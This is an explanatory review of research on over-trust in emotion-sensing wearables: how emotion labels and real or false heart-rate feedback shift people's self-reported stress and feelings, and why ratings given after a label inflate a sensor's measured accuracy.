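# Over-trust in automated emotion sensing and the effect of emotion labels on how people say they feel

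## What emotion sensors measure and what it means to over-trust one

An emotion recognition system is software that infers how a person feels from signals such as the face, voice, written words, heart rate or sweat. These systems run in watches, rings, phones, cameras and writing tools, and many show the person they measure an emotion label, which is the result as a word, score or colour. The Oura Ring, for example, sorts its wearer's stress into four states: stressed, engaged, relaxed and restored (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *AnnoSense*).

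People over-trust a system when they believe it is more accurate than it is. Over-trust tends to produce over-reliance, which means giving the system's output more weight in a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Both happen with many machines, but errors about emotion can be harder to notice. A driver who follows a faulty navigation system into a dead end soon discovers the error, but someone wrongly labelled "stressed" may never discover it, because there is no clear external evidence of what they feel and because accepting the label may itself make them tense.

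### From signal to label

Emotion sensing starts with physical measurements, which do not yet identify an emotion. Many wristbands record electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat) and use light to track the pulse of blood under the skin. A camera records facial movements, which researchers often describe with the Facial Action Coding System, an anatomical catalogue that gives each muscle movement a code. *More than just smiling* explains that pulling up the lip corners is simply action unit 12 in this catalogue.

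An emotion-sensing model learns to map signals to emotion categories from examples that someone has already labelled. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to label them. The researcher can label a recording by what the task should have made people feel, an observer can judge it, or the participants can rate themselves. The choice affects what the model learns. The widely used WESAD dataset, for example, contains recordings of 15 people reading neutral text, watching funny clips, meditating and taking a standard stress test involving public speaking and mental arithmetic. A model that learns "stress" from the task labels in such a dataset has, strictly speaking, learned to recognise people who are taking the test. *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research* (Montag, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same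 weakness in face data. A person in deep mourning may smile, and if an annotator labels the face "happy", the model will learn to associate that smile with the wrong emotion.

Many models rate a moment on two scales, arousal (how activated a feeling is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is), often only as high or low. In the last step, a designer chooses the word that the interface shows for that rating. "High arousal" could become "stressed", "engaged" or "excited", and the sensor data doesn't determine which.

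A raised pulse shows how much meaning these later steps add. Suppose a watch correctly records a rise from 70 to 110 beats a minute. The wearer may be afraid or excited, or may have just climbed the stairs. Heart rate is little help in telling fear from excitement, because they differ in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), and climbing stairs need not involve any emotion. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study of nurses in which heart-rate monitoring classified 87% of their time as active, while a motion sensor classified 27%. Stress may explain some of that gap, since it can raise the pulse of someone who is barely moving, but heart rate alone cannot show how much. Consumer products have the same problem. One study listed in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* found that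 a Garmin stress score was associated with intense positive mood but not with high-arousal negative mood.

Skin signals have the same problem. *Electrodermal Activity, Behavior, and Context in Autistic People with High Support Needs* describes records of high skin responses during activities with no sign of discomfort, and of low responses alongside avoidance behaviour.

### Two accounts of what an emotion is

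Whether the added meaning is a reasonable inference or a guess depends partly on what emotions are, and psychologists disagree about that. Paul Ekman championed what is usually called basic emotion theory, which holds that evolution built a few distinct emotions (anger, fear, disgust, happiness, surprise and sadness) into everyone, each with characteristic signs. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain makes each instance of an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations in light of the situation, past experience and learned concepts. On her theory, the same pounding heart can be part of fear on one occasion and excitement on another.

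Much of the evidence concerns faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the expected facial configuration and a measure of the matching emotion averaged 0.31, and people showed the expected configuration in about 22% of the episodes in which they had the emotion. These results seem to count against characteristic signs of emotion, but basic emotion theorists reply that people hide their feelings, follow local rules about what to show, and differ in their facial muscles, so a real signature can exist and often stay hidden. *Faking It Isn't Making It* describes general agreement that smiling goes with happiness more often than chance, and that the link is weak and variable. The dispute is over whether the variation is noise around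 a signature or part of what emotions are.

The two accounts differ on whether a machine can correct a person about their emotions. If fear is a distinct state with its own signs, a person can be afraid without noticing, and a good enough sensor could detect the fear they missed, much as a thermometer can reveal a fever. If people construct fear partly from context and concepts, a sensor can correct someone about their pulse, but there is no separate fear for it to detect beyond the person's interpretation. On Barrett's account, people's reports can still be wrong because they misremember, answer carelessly or lie. A system with enough information about their situation and history might also predict their answers very well.

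They also differ on whether a label can help to make the feeling it names. For Barrett, concepts are among the ingredients of an emotion, so someone who reads the word "anxious" while ambiguously aroused could come to feel more anxious. On Ekman's account, a word cannot by itself turn excitement into fear, but news about oneself can set off a new emotion, such as worry at seeing a high stress score. Both accounts therefore allow a label to change a feeling, but they predict different changes. On Barrett's account the feeling should move towards the emotion named, whereas on Ekman's the reaction could be any emotion, and someone who reads that they are angry may well be amused.

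Authority over one's own feelings can mean being the most accurate source on them or being entitled to the last word. Montag and colleagues favour letting the people in a recording label it themselves, but concede that this fails when someone's introspection is poor, so the first kind of authority has limits. The second kind is harder to take away. The philosopher Lydia Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that autonomy depends on weighing one's motives against one's beliefs and desires, which requires knowing one's own emotional dispositions. Farina mainly worries about machines that have too much information about people's emotions and could use it to steer them, but the argument also applies to machines that have too little, provided people believe them. For example, after a month of wrong labels, someone might reasonably conclude that seeing a certain friend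 is stressful and stop seeing that friend.

### How well the readings match what people report

How much a person should defer to a label therefore depends largely on its accuracy, which falls outside the laboratory. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) attributes the drop to movement that corrupts the signal, people taking the device off, and confounding factors in daily life. Kwon and colleagues measured the drop for models that detect stress from wristband data. Their score is the chance that a model ranks a random stressed moment above a random calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models scored about 0.90 on the WESAD laboratory data, but only 0.54 to 0.56 on recordings of hospital nurses at work. The nurses had rated their stress infrequently and after the fact, so some of the failure may come from the ratings rather than the bodily signals.

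*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, found more mixed results. It tested 16 model designs on 19 datasets of skin and pulse signals, scoring them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. For valence, the best model scored 0.98 on WESAD, a laboratory dataset, but only about 0.4 on a 13-week study of university students. Real-life data did not always produce low scores, however. The best model reached 0.94 on a dataset from 88 people who wore a wristband for five days in daily life. All these scores are on the high side because each comes from whichever model did best on that dataset. They are also hard to compare across datasets because F1 depends on how common each answer is.

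Speech gives some indication of how people feel, mostly through the words. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young American adults, who also rated how they felt. For people whose data had not been used to train the models, predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation. Tone of voice alone, measured by conventional features such as pitch and loudness, reached 0.15 at most. The researchers had asked people to talk about their situation, thoughts and feelings, which made prediction easier. A smaller study, *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, found that students' voices changed with how good or bad they felt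 from day to day, but found no reliable link with arousal.

High accuracy figures for face-reading systems may measure agreement with observers rather than with how people say they feel. *WELD* (2025), a dataset from a camera system that ran in a workplace for about 30 months, reports 88.2% agreement between the system and two trained coders on 1,000 video frames. The coders saw the same faces but had no access to how the employees felt, and the dataset's own description calls the system's readings of anger inflated. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) studied people handing objects back and forth with a robot, and compared an AI model's descriptions of their emotions with those given by observers and by the people themselves. Similarity was 0.860 with the observers' descriptions and 0.693 with the people's own, which they gave afterwards; the delay may account for part of the gap. Agreement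 with self-report can be high. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* found correlations for valence of 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another, but no significant correlation for arousal in either.

Training on observers' judgements is part of the problem. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) took models trained on outsiders' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on people who had rated themselves after speaking a monologue. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was near 0 for activation (their word for arousal) and about 0.3 for valence. When the speaker was talking about something of great personal significance, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A language model had scored the significance, so the grouping is rough, but the pattern makes sense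 because people show their feelings more openly when the subject matters to them. A system will do worst during the uneventful parts of an ordinary day, when a watch does most of its labelling.

How accurate a model appears also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (Coles, Perz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 teams used pulse, sweat, breathing and muscle activity to predict how 30 laboratory participants rated their feelings while watching videos. Every team beat random guessing in every test, but teams beat a strategy of always predicting the average rating in only 46% of tests. The organisers then replaced the bodily signals with random noise in three of the most promising models, and the predictions got worse by at most 0.33 points on a 9-point scale.

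Always guessing the average works even better in daily life, because the guess can be each person's own average. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, followed 133 people for two weeks. Predicting that people would feel as they usually do gave an error of 0.66 points on a 7-point scale for negative mood. Adding their recent moods and phone data on location, calls and screen use reduced the error to 0.62, and made no significant difference for positive mood. Other results are more encouraging. Woll, Müther and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Mood in Daily Life from Accelerometer Data*, used 15 minutes of movement data to explain 20 to 38% of the variation in mood among 259 people, though they compared their predictions with the average of the whole group, not each person's own. *Personalized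 modeling of stress and blood pressure reactivity using mobile health data* found that models fitted to one person at a time predicted self-reported stress far better than a shared model, scoring 0.85 against 0.64 on the ranking measure that Kwon and colleagues used. That study had only 20 participants, but it suggests that a device trained on its owner's ratings deserves more trust than a new one.

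### How much weight a reading deserves

Appropriate reliance has a simple formula, at least in an idealised case. A person rates their own stress from 0 to 10, and a device gives its own number. Neither is exactly right. Let the person's errors have a standard deviation of s and the machine's a standard deviation of m, and let both sets of errors be unbiased (they average out to zero) and independent (the size of one says nothing about the other). If the person puts a weight w on the machine's number and 1 − w on their own, the variance of the combined error is (1 − w)²s² + w²m². It is smallest when

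w = s² / (s² + m²)

If s = 1 and m = 2, the machine's errors are typically twice as large as the person's, and the best weight for its reading is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Someone who feels 3 out of 10 and sees a reading of 7 should move a fifth of the way, to 3.8. Moving to 5 is over-reliance, and the typical error of such an equal blend is about 1.12, which is worse than the 1.0 from ignoring the machine. In this example, any weight above 0.4 is worse than none. Ignoring the machine is also a much smaller mistake than adopting its reading outright, since the best blend only lowers the error from 1.0 to about 0.89, while adopting the reading doubles it to 2.0.

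The formula also shows how over-trust leads to over-reliance. A person who believes the machine is as accurate as they are will use m = 1, get a weight of 0.5 and land on 5. But a person who judges the machine correctly and underestimates their own self-knowledge, taking s to be 2, also lands on 5. An observer who sees only their answers can't tell which mistake each person made. The first person needs facts about the device, while the second needs some confidence in their own judgement.

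Each assumption is doubtful for emotion. A stress detector that mistakes climbing stairs for stress has a predictable bias toward overestimating stress. The machine's errors may also not be independent of the person's. If a writing tool infers mood from a person's own words, any mistake the person made in choosing those words will also affect the tool's estimate. With s = 1 and m = 2, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors is enough to reduce the best weight on the machine to zero.

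A deeper difficulty is that s and m are distances from a true value, which someone has to define. Researchers mostly use self-report as the ground truth (*Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*, 2026). Taken literally, this sets s to zero, so the formula never gives the machine any weight. But self-reports are imperfect. The mood scales that Zhu and colleagues used had within-person reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 would mean no random error, so even a perfect sensor would sometimes have disagreed with them. Without a standard independent of both the person and the machine, researchers can show that the two disagree but not which is wrong. On Barrett's account, there may be no settled value to measure until the person has made sense of the moment.

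Finally, the formula assumes that the true value doesn't change while the person works out an answer. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* warns that reporting an emotion can alter it. Reading a label might do so too. If someone whose true value is 3 sees a label of 7, worries, and rises to 5, then 5 is now the right answer, but the numbers are the same as if the person had over-relied on the label.

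### Three effects of a label

When a person's self-report moves towards a label, at least three things may have happened. The label may have led them to notice something they had missed, such as a clenched jaw. It may have changed only the report, so that they feel the same but tick a higher number. Or it may have changed the feeling. The second and third make up the suggestion effect, a shift towards the label that does not depend on its accuracy. One common source of a changed report is the demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher expects and report that. A person might also sincerely decide that a feeling they had been rating 3 is one the device rates 7, and adjust their use of the scale.

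To separate information from suggestion, an experiment needs false feedback, meaning readings that the experimenter sets and presents as real. If the experimenter randomly assigns people to see "stressed" or "calm", the label carries no information about them, so any average difference between the groups comes from suggestion. To show that true labels inform people, an experiment has to compare them with false labels and find that the true ones bring people's reports closer to something other than the label, such as their later performance or the account of someone who knows them well.

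Telling whether a label changed a person's feeling or only their report of it is harder, because nobody can observe the feeling directly. Experimenters can look for responses that people do not produce at will, such as a change in pulse or sweating after a false label. Such a change is evidence that the label affected more than the person's answer. The absence of a change is weaker evidence that only the answer was affected, at least on Barrett's view that the same bodily state can be part of different emotions. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a person who takes a break after reading "stressed" may be acting on the belief that they are stressed rather than on any tension they feel.

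Experimenters need a separate control for the demand effect. They can hide the study's purpose behind a cover story, collect the ratings anonymously, or give different groups different ideas of what the researchers expect and see whether the ratings follow. Research on facial feedback, the idea that posing a smile makes people feel happier, has also faced the objection that demand explains its results. In a 2022 paper cited by Coles and colleagues, Coles, Gaertner and others concluded that demand and participants' beliefs can change the size of the facial feedback effect but do not fully explain it.

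## Seeing one's own heart rate: the Eindhoven stress experiment

Even accurate readings can change what people say they feel. *In Sync* (van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in which people saw their own heart rate live during a series of short tasks. The experiment tested whether their stress ratings came to follow the readings. Because the readings were real, the experiment is closer to wearing a heart-rate watch than a study with false feedback would be. Real readings also make the result harder to interpret, because someone whose rating moves towards a true reading may have learned from it or simply copied it.

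The 74 participants, aged 18 to 67, each did 20 one-minute tasks at a computer. Ten tasks were mildly stressful, such as repeatedly subtracting 17, starting from 1149, listening to sudden bursts of noise, or recording a voicemail for a job application. The other ten were relaxing, such as watching a film of a quiet beach or doing a guided breathing exercise. The two kinds alternated so that stress would not build up.

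Electrodes on the chest recorded everyone's heartbeat. One group saw no readings. A second group saw a small window in the corner of the screen with their current heart rate and a graph of roughly the last three minutes, and the researchers told them it showed their heart rate. A third group saw the same window, but the researchers told them it showed their stress level.

After each task, participants rated how stressed, tense, calm and relaxed they had felt on 7-point scales, and the researchers combined the four ratings into one stress score. At the end, participants rated all 20 tasks again from memory, on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis covers 66 people. The researchers excluded four others who had exercised or consumed caffeine beforehand, two with unusable heart recordings, one who had apparently misunderstood the final scale, and one whose two sets of ratings matched exceptionally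 poorly.

### How closely the ratings followed the heart

The three groups reported about the same amount of stress on average, but they differed in which tasks they rated as stressful. For each participant, van Dijk and colleagues correlated the 20 heart rates with the 20 stress ratings. This within-person correlation is high when someone reports more stress in the tasks where their heart beats faster. It isn't affected by differences between people, such as a naturally fast pulse or a habit of giving high ratings.

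The correlations differed between the groups (F(2, 63) = 12.07, p < 0.001). If the display had no effect, differences this large would turn up less than once in a thousand such experiments. Ratings followed heart rate more closely among people who saw their heart rate than among people who saw nothing (p = 0.001), and the same was true of ratings from memory.

One correlation per person doesn't show how closely heart rate and stress ratings matched in each task, so the researchers also calculated a difference score. They converted each heart rate and stress rating into a distance from that person's average, in standard deviations, and took the gap between the two. If someone's heart rate during the voicemail task was 1.5 standard deviations above their average and their stress rating was 0.5 above, the score for that task would be 1.0. A score of 0 is a perfect match. The scores also differed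 between the groups (F(2, 1204) = 17.34, p < 0.001) and were smaller among people who saw the display.

Calling the trace a "stress level" rather than a heart rate may have brought ratings slightly closer to it, but the evidence is weak. The two groups differed marginally on the difference score (p = 0.057) and not significantly on the correlation. The display also had no significant effect on how well people remembered their earlier ratings, but there was little room for improvement because the two sets of ratings already correlated at about 0.8 without it.

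A stress rating that matches heart rate more closely is not necessarily more accurate. Joyce Westerink, one of the experimenters, points out in Cursor's *Can wearables improve our wellbeing?* that exercise and heat also change the pulse. Even at a computer, speaking aloud can raise it without any stress. If a participant felt calm while recording the voicemail but raised their stress rating after seeing a high reading, the rating would match their heart rate better but be less accurate.

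### Who reacted to the words "stress level"

The equal averages may hide opposite reactions in different people. Participants filled in questionnaires on anxiety sensitivity, the tendency to fear harmless bodily sensations such as a pounding heart, and neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions. People with higher anxiety sensitivity reported more stress only in the group that believed the display showed their stress level. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the display made these people anxious by drawing their attention to harmless changes in their bodies. If so, the label changed how they felt as well as what they reported, and a stress tracker could cause some of the stress it displays in people with high anxiety sensitivity.

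People who scored higher on neuroticism reported more stress in the group that saw no readings, but not in either group with a display. Van Dijk and colleagues think the display may have reassured them, because people who see themselves as easily upset may expect a stronger bodily reaction than they actually have.

Both findings are tentative. The estimated slope linking anxiety sensitivity to reported stress was 0.25 in the "stress level" group (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42), 0.09 in the "heart rate" group (−0.12 to 0.29) and 0.05 in the group without a display. Only the first differs significantly from zero, but the two intervals overlap widely, so the slopes may not differ from each other. With 66 people in three groups, the experiment was small for detecting such differences. Still, a word on the screen might harm some users and not others, which is a reason to test the wording of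 heart rate displays, and also of displays of skin readings, which a designer could describe as either engagement or stress.

### Bodily awareness or deference

Van Dijk and colleagues offer two explanations for the closer match. The display may have made people more aware of their bodies, so that they considered signs such as a racing heart or tense shoulders when answering. Or people may have deferred to the display, treating it as more objective than their own experience and adjusting their answers when the two disagreed. If the display raised awareness, the label would have informed people about how they felt. Deference can change people's answers without changing how they feel, and too much of it is over-reliance.

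A third route is that the display affects the heart itself. A later laboratory study, *The Effects of Visual Displays in Attenuating Discrepancies*, randomly assigned people to see or not see their heart rate and blood pressure readings during a standard social stress test. Those who could see the readings had higher physiological arousal but reported no more stress than those who could not, and the bodily measures matched the reports poorly. This result does not fit easily with the Eindhoven one, though a single demanding test differs from 20 short tasks that people can compare with each other. The later study shows that researchers can't assume the bodily signal stays the same when people can see it.

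Van Dijk and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with false heart rates, a technique psychologists had used since the 1960s, to test whether people defer to the display or whether it prompts them to pay attention to their bodies. If they defer to it, their ratings should follow the false heart rate. If it prompts them to pay attention to their bodies, their ratings should either stay as they were or move closer to their real heart rate, which they cannot see.

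Kersten-van Dijk, the first author, later ran a version of this experiment for a doctoral thesis, *Quantified stress* (2018). According to IO+'s *Stress trackers are fine, but we rather rely on our feelings* (2018), a news report on the thesis, a graph that did not show people's own heart rate had almost exactly the same effect as a real one. People who saw the false graph gave better estimates than people who saw no graph. Kersten-van Dijk concluded that the information in the feedback matters less than the encouragement to listen to one's body.

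This is evidence for awareness, but its strength depends on what the fake graph looked like, which the news report does not describe. If the graph was a recording of someone else doing the same tasks, it probably rose during the mental arithmetic and fell during the beach film, much as the viewer's own heart rate did. Someone who simply copied it would then also have given ratings closer to their real heart rate. A graph that rose when the viewer's heart slowed would distinguish awareness from copying much better, because copying it would pull the ratings away from the real heart rate.

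Other parts of the thesis suggest that deference has limits. IO+ describes an experiment in which about 120 people saw a sometimes incorrect graph while reporting their stress. They relied much more on their own judgement than on the graph. In a field study, Kersten-van Dijk gave 27 people a stress tracker for three weeks. Many distrusted its readings, and most stopped using it before the end.

### Why ratings given after a label cannot test the sensor

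Even modest deference to a sensor makes its accuracy harder to measure. If people see the sensor's output before giving the self-reports used as ground truth, the test partly measures the sensor's agreement with itself.

The following example is invented. Let F be how stressed people feel and S the sensor's reading, both standardised, which means rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the true correlation between them, r, be 0.30. People who see no reading report exactly what they feel, so a test finds the correct figure of 0.30. People who see the reading blend it into their answer with a weight w of 0.4:

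report = 0.6F + 0.4S

The correlation between these reports and the sensor is

((1 − w)r + w) / √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)r)

With these numbers, the numerator is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58 and the denominator is √0.664, or about 0.81, so the correlation is about 0.71. The sensor appears to account for about half of the variation in stress instead of 9%, although it has not improved. The reports have become a worse measure of felt stress, since their correlation with it has dropped from 1 to about 0.88.

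The inflation does not require much deference, and it does not require a sensor that works:

| Weight people give the reading | Apparent correlation if the true one is 0.30 | Apparent correlation if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Even people who give the device a weight of 0.2, trusting their own judgement four times as much, raise its score from 0.30 to 0.50. At a weight of 0.4, a device that produces random numbers would score 0.55, higher than a real sensor that its developers had tested properly.

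A true correlation of 0.30 is a realistic starting point, because *Capturing inter-individual variability in stress dynamics with heart rate traces* found a correlation of 0.29 between the rise in people's heart rate during a stressful task and the change in physical arousal they reported. This is only a rough guide, since the figure compares different people, whereas a watch has to track one person over time.

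The example assumes that the label changes only what people report. If it also changed what they felt, their reports would be accurate and the high correlation would be genuine, but the sensor would have helped cause the stress it seemed to detect. The sensor would be no more accurate than before for people who couldn't see its labels. If the label made people more aware of their bodies, part of the rise in correlation could come from more accurate reports. The correlation is the same in each case, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

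A text-labelling study provides direct evidence that showing people a model's answers inflates the model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others first saw suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, and when the researchers used their labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. These participants also felt more confident in their answers, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. They were judging other people's words, though, and people may be harder to sway about their own feelings.

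The same mistake can enter a system's training. *An Adaptive System for Wearable Devices to Detect Stress Using Physiological Signals* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wearable that sends a notification when its model predicts stress, asking whether the person has felt stressed in the past five minutes. The model then trains on the answer. Because the notification arrives only when the model has predicted stress, it reveals the prediction to the wearer. If the wearer goes along with a false alarm, it enters the training data as a correct detection. With the wearer's consent, it can also enter the training data for the general model that new users start with. The proposed system lets people answer "no" or "I cannot tell" and encourages them to report stress unprompted, which should catch some errors.

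The simplest fix is to collect the rating before showing the label, but this is incomplete because earlier labels can shape later answers. Someone whose watch has labeled the Monday meeting stressful for a month may rate the next one as stressful before looking at the watch. A safer test shows some people no labels, as the Eindhoven researchers did with one of their groups, and calculates the sensor's accuracy from those people alone. To collect training data, a device could ask for ratings at random times, so that being asked doesn't hint at what the sensor detected.

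### Being measured without seeing the reading

All three Eindhoven groups wore electrodes, whether or not they could see a reading, so the experiment could not show whether being measured affects what people report. Vasta, Andrao and colleagues (2025) tested this at an art museum in Rovereto, Italy, in *The impact of wearing a heart rate monitoring wristband*. The researchers randomly assigned 70 visitors to tour an exhibition with or without a wristband, which they described as an experimental heart rate monitor. The wearers expected to receive feedback on their own emotions afterwards, and the others expected to hear about the emotions of previous visitors. Everyone rated their feelings before receiving any feedback.

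Wearers reported a stronger feeling of beauty (p = 0.026) and more relaxation (p = 0.018). The groups did not differ significantly in fascination, enchantment, vitality, boredom or the feeling of ugliness. The difference was still there when visitors repeated the questionnaire at least six days later. Wearers also recognised more of the artworks. Vasta and colleagues suggest that expecting to be measured made people pay more attention to their emotions, but they acknowledge that the novelty of the wristband could have had the same effect. The study had no group wearing a gadget that measured nothing, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

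The result is also statistically fragile. Vasta and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and neither p-value would pass a strict correction for testing five pleasant emotions separately. The emotion analysis covers only the 52 people who completed both sessions. The wristband group lost 5 of its 31 members and the other group lost 13 of its 39, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment had evened out.

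After the questionnaire, the experimenters told each wearer that their heart had been slowest in a particular room, and that its paintings had therefore calmed them most. They had actually picked the room without regard to the readings. Of the 29 wearers who answered, 22 said they related to this description. Visitors without a wristband were told only that other people usually felt calmest in that room, and 15 of 37 said they related to that. It is easy to agree with a plausible remark about a pleasant visit, and the visitors did not rate their feelings about the room before and after hearing it. Even so, the comparison suggests that people accept a claim about their feelings more readily when it seems to come from their own body.

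A general lift in mood from wearing a sensor distorts a test of it less than seeing its labels does. If every wearer rated their relaxation half a point higher, the average would be wrong but the correlation with the sensor would not change. The correlation would change if wearing the device also made people notice their pulse more. A developer could detect that only by measuring some people with a sensor they had stopped noticing or did not know was there.

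## False heart rates: from Valins's 1966 experiment to a vibrating wristband

The museum visitors heard one false sentence about their hearts after their tour ended. Other experimenters have played people a false heartbeat while they were having the feeling they would later rate. As with any false feedback, an average shift in those ratings has to come from suggestion.

### Valins's photographs

In 1966 the American psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students ten slides of semi-nude women. He taped a microphone to each man's chest and told him that it would let him hear his own heartbeat. The sounds came from a tape recording. One group heard their supposed heart rate rise sharply at five of the slides and stay steady at the other five. Another group heard it fall at five slides and stay steady at the rest. Control groups heard the same tapes, but Valins did not present the sounds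 as heartbeats.

The men who thought they were hearing their own hearts preferred the slides at which the rate had changed. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 experiments with true or false bodily signals, reports that slides with a rising rate scored highest, followed by those with a falling rate and then those with a steady rate. When Valins offered the men photographs as payment, they also tended to pick the slides with a changing rate. Several weeks later, in an interview that Valins had disguised as unrelated, they still ranked the women in those slides higher.

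Valins built on the work of Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, who argued in 1962 that an emotion consists of bodily arousal plus an explanation for it. They injected people with adrenaline, misled some of them about its effects, and left them with an actor who behaved either cheerfully or angrily. They reported that people who couldn't explain their arousal tended to take on the actor's mood. Their evidence was weak, because people injected with salt water often reported much the same moods. In 1979 Marshall and Zimbardo, and separately Maslach, tried to reproduce the result and found that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant even in cheerful company.

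Valins's experiment does not depend on theirs, since he used no drug. He concluded that people need only believe their heart has reacted. But the false sounds may also have caused real physical reactions in the men. In several of the later repetitions that Sun and colleagues review, men who heard a rising heart rate had larger real changes in heart rate or sweating than men who heard a steady one.

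In a follow-up, Valins told the men afterwards that the sounds had been a deception. They accepted this, but *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions* (Valins, 2005) reports that their attitudes towards the pictures were the same as those of men he had not told. Valins attributed this to self-persuasion. A man who thinks he hears his heart jump looks at the slide again for the reason and notices, say, an attractive smile, which he is still aware of after learning that the sounds were false.

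The same thing happens with other kinds of false feedback. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people received random scores on an unfamiliar task. Telling them the scores were random did not remove the impressions the scores had left, but a longer debriefing worked better because it explained how such impressions persist. A watch owner who learns that last month's stress scores were faulty may likewise keep dreading the meetings it marked as stressful.

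### A slow pulse on the wrist

In 2016, Jean Costa and colleagues at Cornell University used Valins's deception in a wristband called EmotionCheck, which taps the wrist in the rhythm of a slow heartbeat to calm its wearer. They tested it on 67 students aged 19 to 30 who had to give a presentation. One group felt no vibration, and another felt their true heart rate. Two more groups felt 60 beats a minute, which is slow for someone about to speak in public. The researchers told one of these groups that the vibration was their heart rate and gave the other no explanation. All the students reported their anxiety on the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 20 items about how tense, calm or worried a person feels at that moment.

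People who took the slow pulse for their own heartbeat reported less anxiety than people who felt no vibration (p = 0.014) and less than people who felt their true heart rate (p = 0.018), so the rate mattered. The two groups that felt 60 beats a minute differed only in the explanation they were given, so comparing them tests whether people also had to believe that the pulse was theirs. Sun and colleagues list no significant difference between these groups, but this is weak evidence that the explanation was irrelevant. With about 17 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or more, which is large for psychology. People who were given no explanation may also have taken the pulse for their own. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), Costa says that wearers who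 aren't really thinking about the vibrations get the impression of feeling their own pulse.

Sun and colleagues list no bodily measurement among EmotionCheck's results, so the lower scores could mean that people were calmer or only that they said they were. An experiment with a similar wristband, Doppel, did take bodily measurements. About 50 people wore it while preparing a speech, and according to PsyPost the researchers told all of them that it was monitoring their blood pressure. The device was off for half of them and pulsed 20% slower than their resting heart rate for the rest, who reported less anxiety (p = 0.007) and had lower skin conductance (p = 0.029). Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* that the two groups' real heart rates did not differ. Nobody had told the participants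 that the pulse was their heartbeat, so a slow rhythm may calm people without any explicit belief about it. But the comparison group felt no pulse, so any gentle distraction from the speech might have worked as well.

In the experiment from Sun and colleagues' review that comes closest to testing an emotion label, Rohrmann and colleagues had 60 men face a public speaking task and gave some of them spoken comments about how aroused their bodies were. Men who heard reassuring comments reported the least anxiety and men who heard arousing ones the most, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Yet the reassured men's heart rates rose the most (p = 0.03). If the reassurance had any effect, it seems to have changed the men's answers, or how they interpreted their arousal, without slowing their hearts.

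### Why a fast heartbeat may do more than a slow one

A calming wristband works only if slow feedback changes feelings, but several experiments have found an effect only from fast feedback. In *The influence of false interoceptive feedback on emotional state and balance responses* (2024), 60 young adults stood for a minute on the ground and then for a minute at the edge of a raised surface. At the edge, 20 received false fast heart-rate feedback, 20 false slow feedback and 20 none. The fast group felt more afraid and less stable than the others and found the task harder, by between 0.79 and 1.78 standard deviations. The slow group did not differ significantly from the group without feedback. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they balanced.

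Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, found the same imbalance with pain. Their 34 participants listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat for a minute before each electric shock. The sound was faster than their resting heart rate, slower, or about the same. They rated the shocks as more intense (by 0.46 standard deviations) and more unpleasant after fast heartbeats than after matching ones. Slow heartbeats made almost no difference (0.08). A second group of 29 people heard tones unrelated to the heart and gave similar pain ratings after fast and slow tones.

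Exercise gives a similar result. *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycling experiment by Iodice and colleagues in which people felt they were working harder when they heard a false fast heartbeat, while a slow one had no effect. It also describes a later study by Costa's group in which slow vibrations reduced stress and improved performance on a maths test, and fast vibrations did the opposite. Slow feedback seems to have worked best as a vibration on the wrist during a stressful mental task. This may be a real limit on when slow feedback works, or a coincidence among a handful of small studies that differ in the task as well as the signal.

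### Inference, search and prediction

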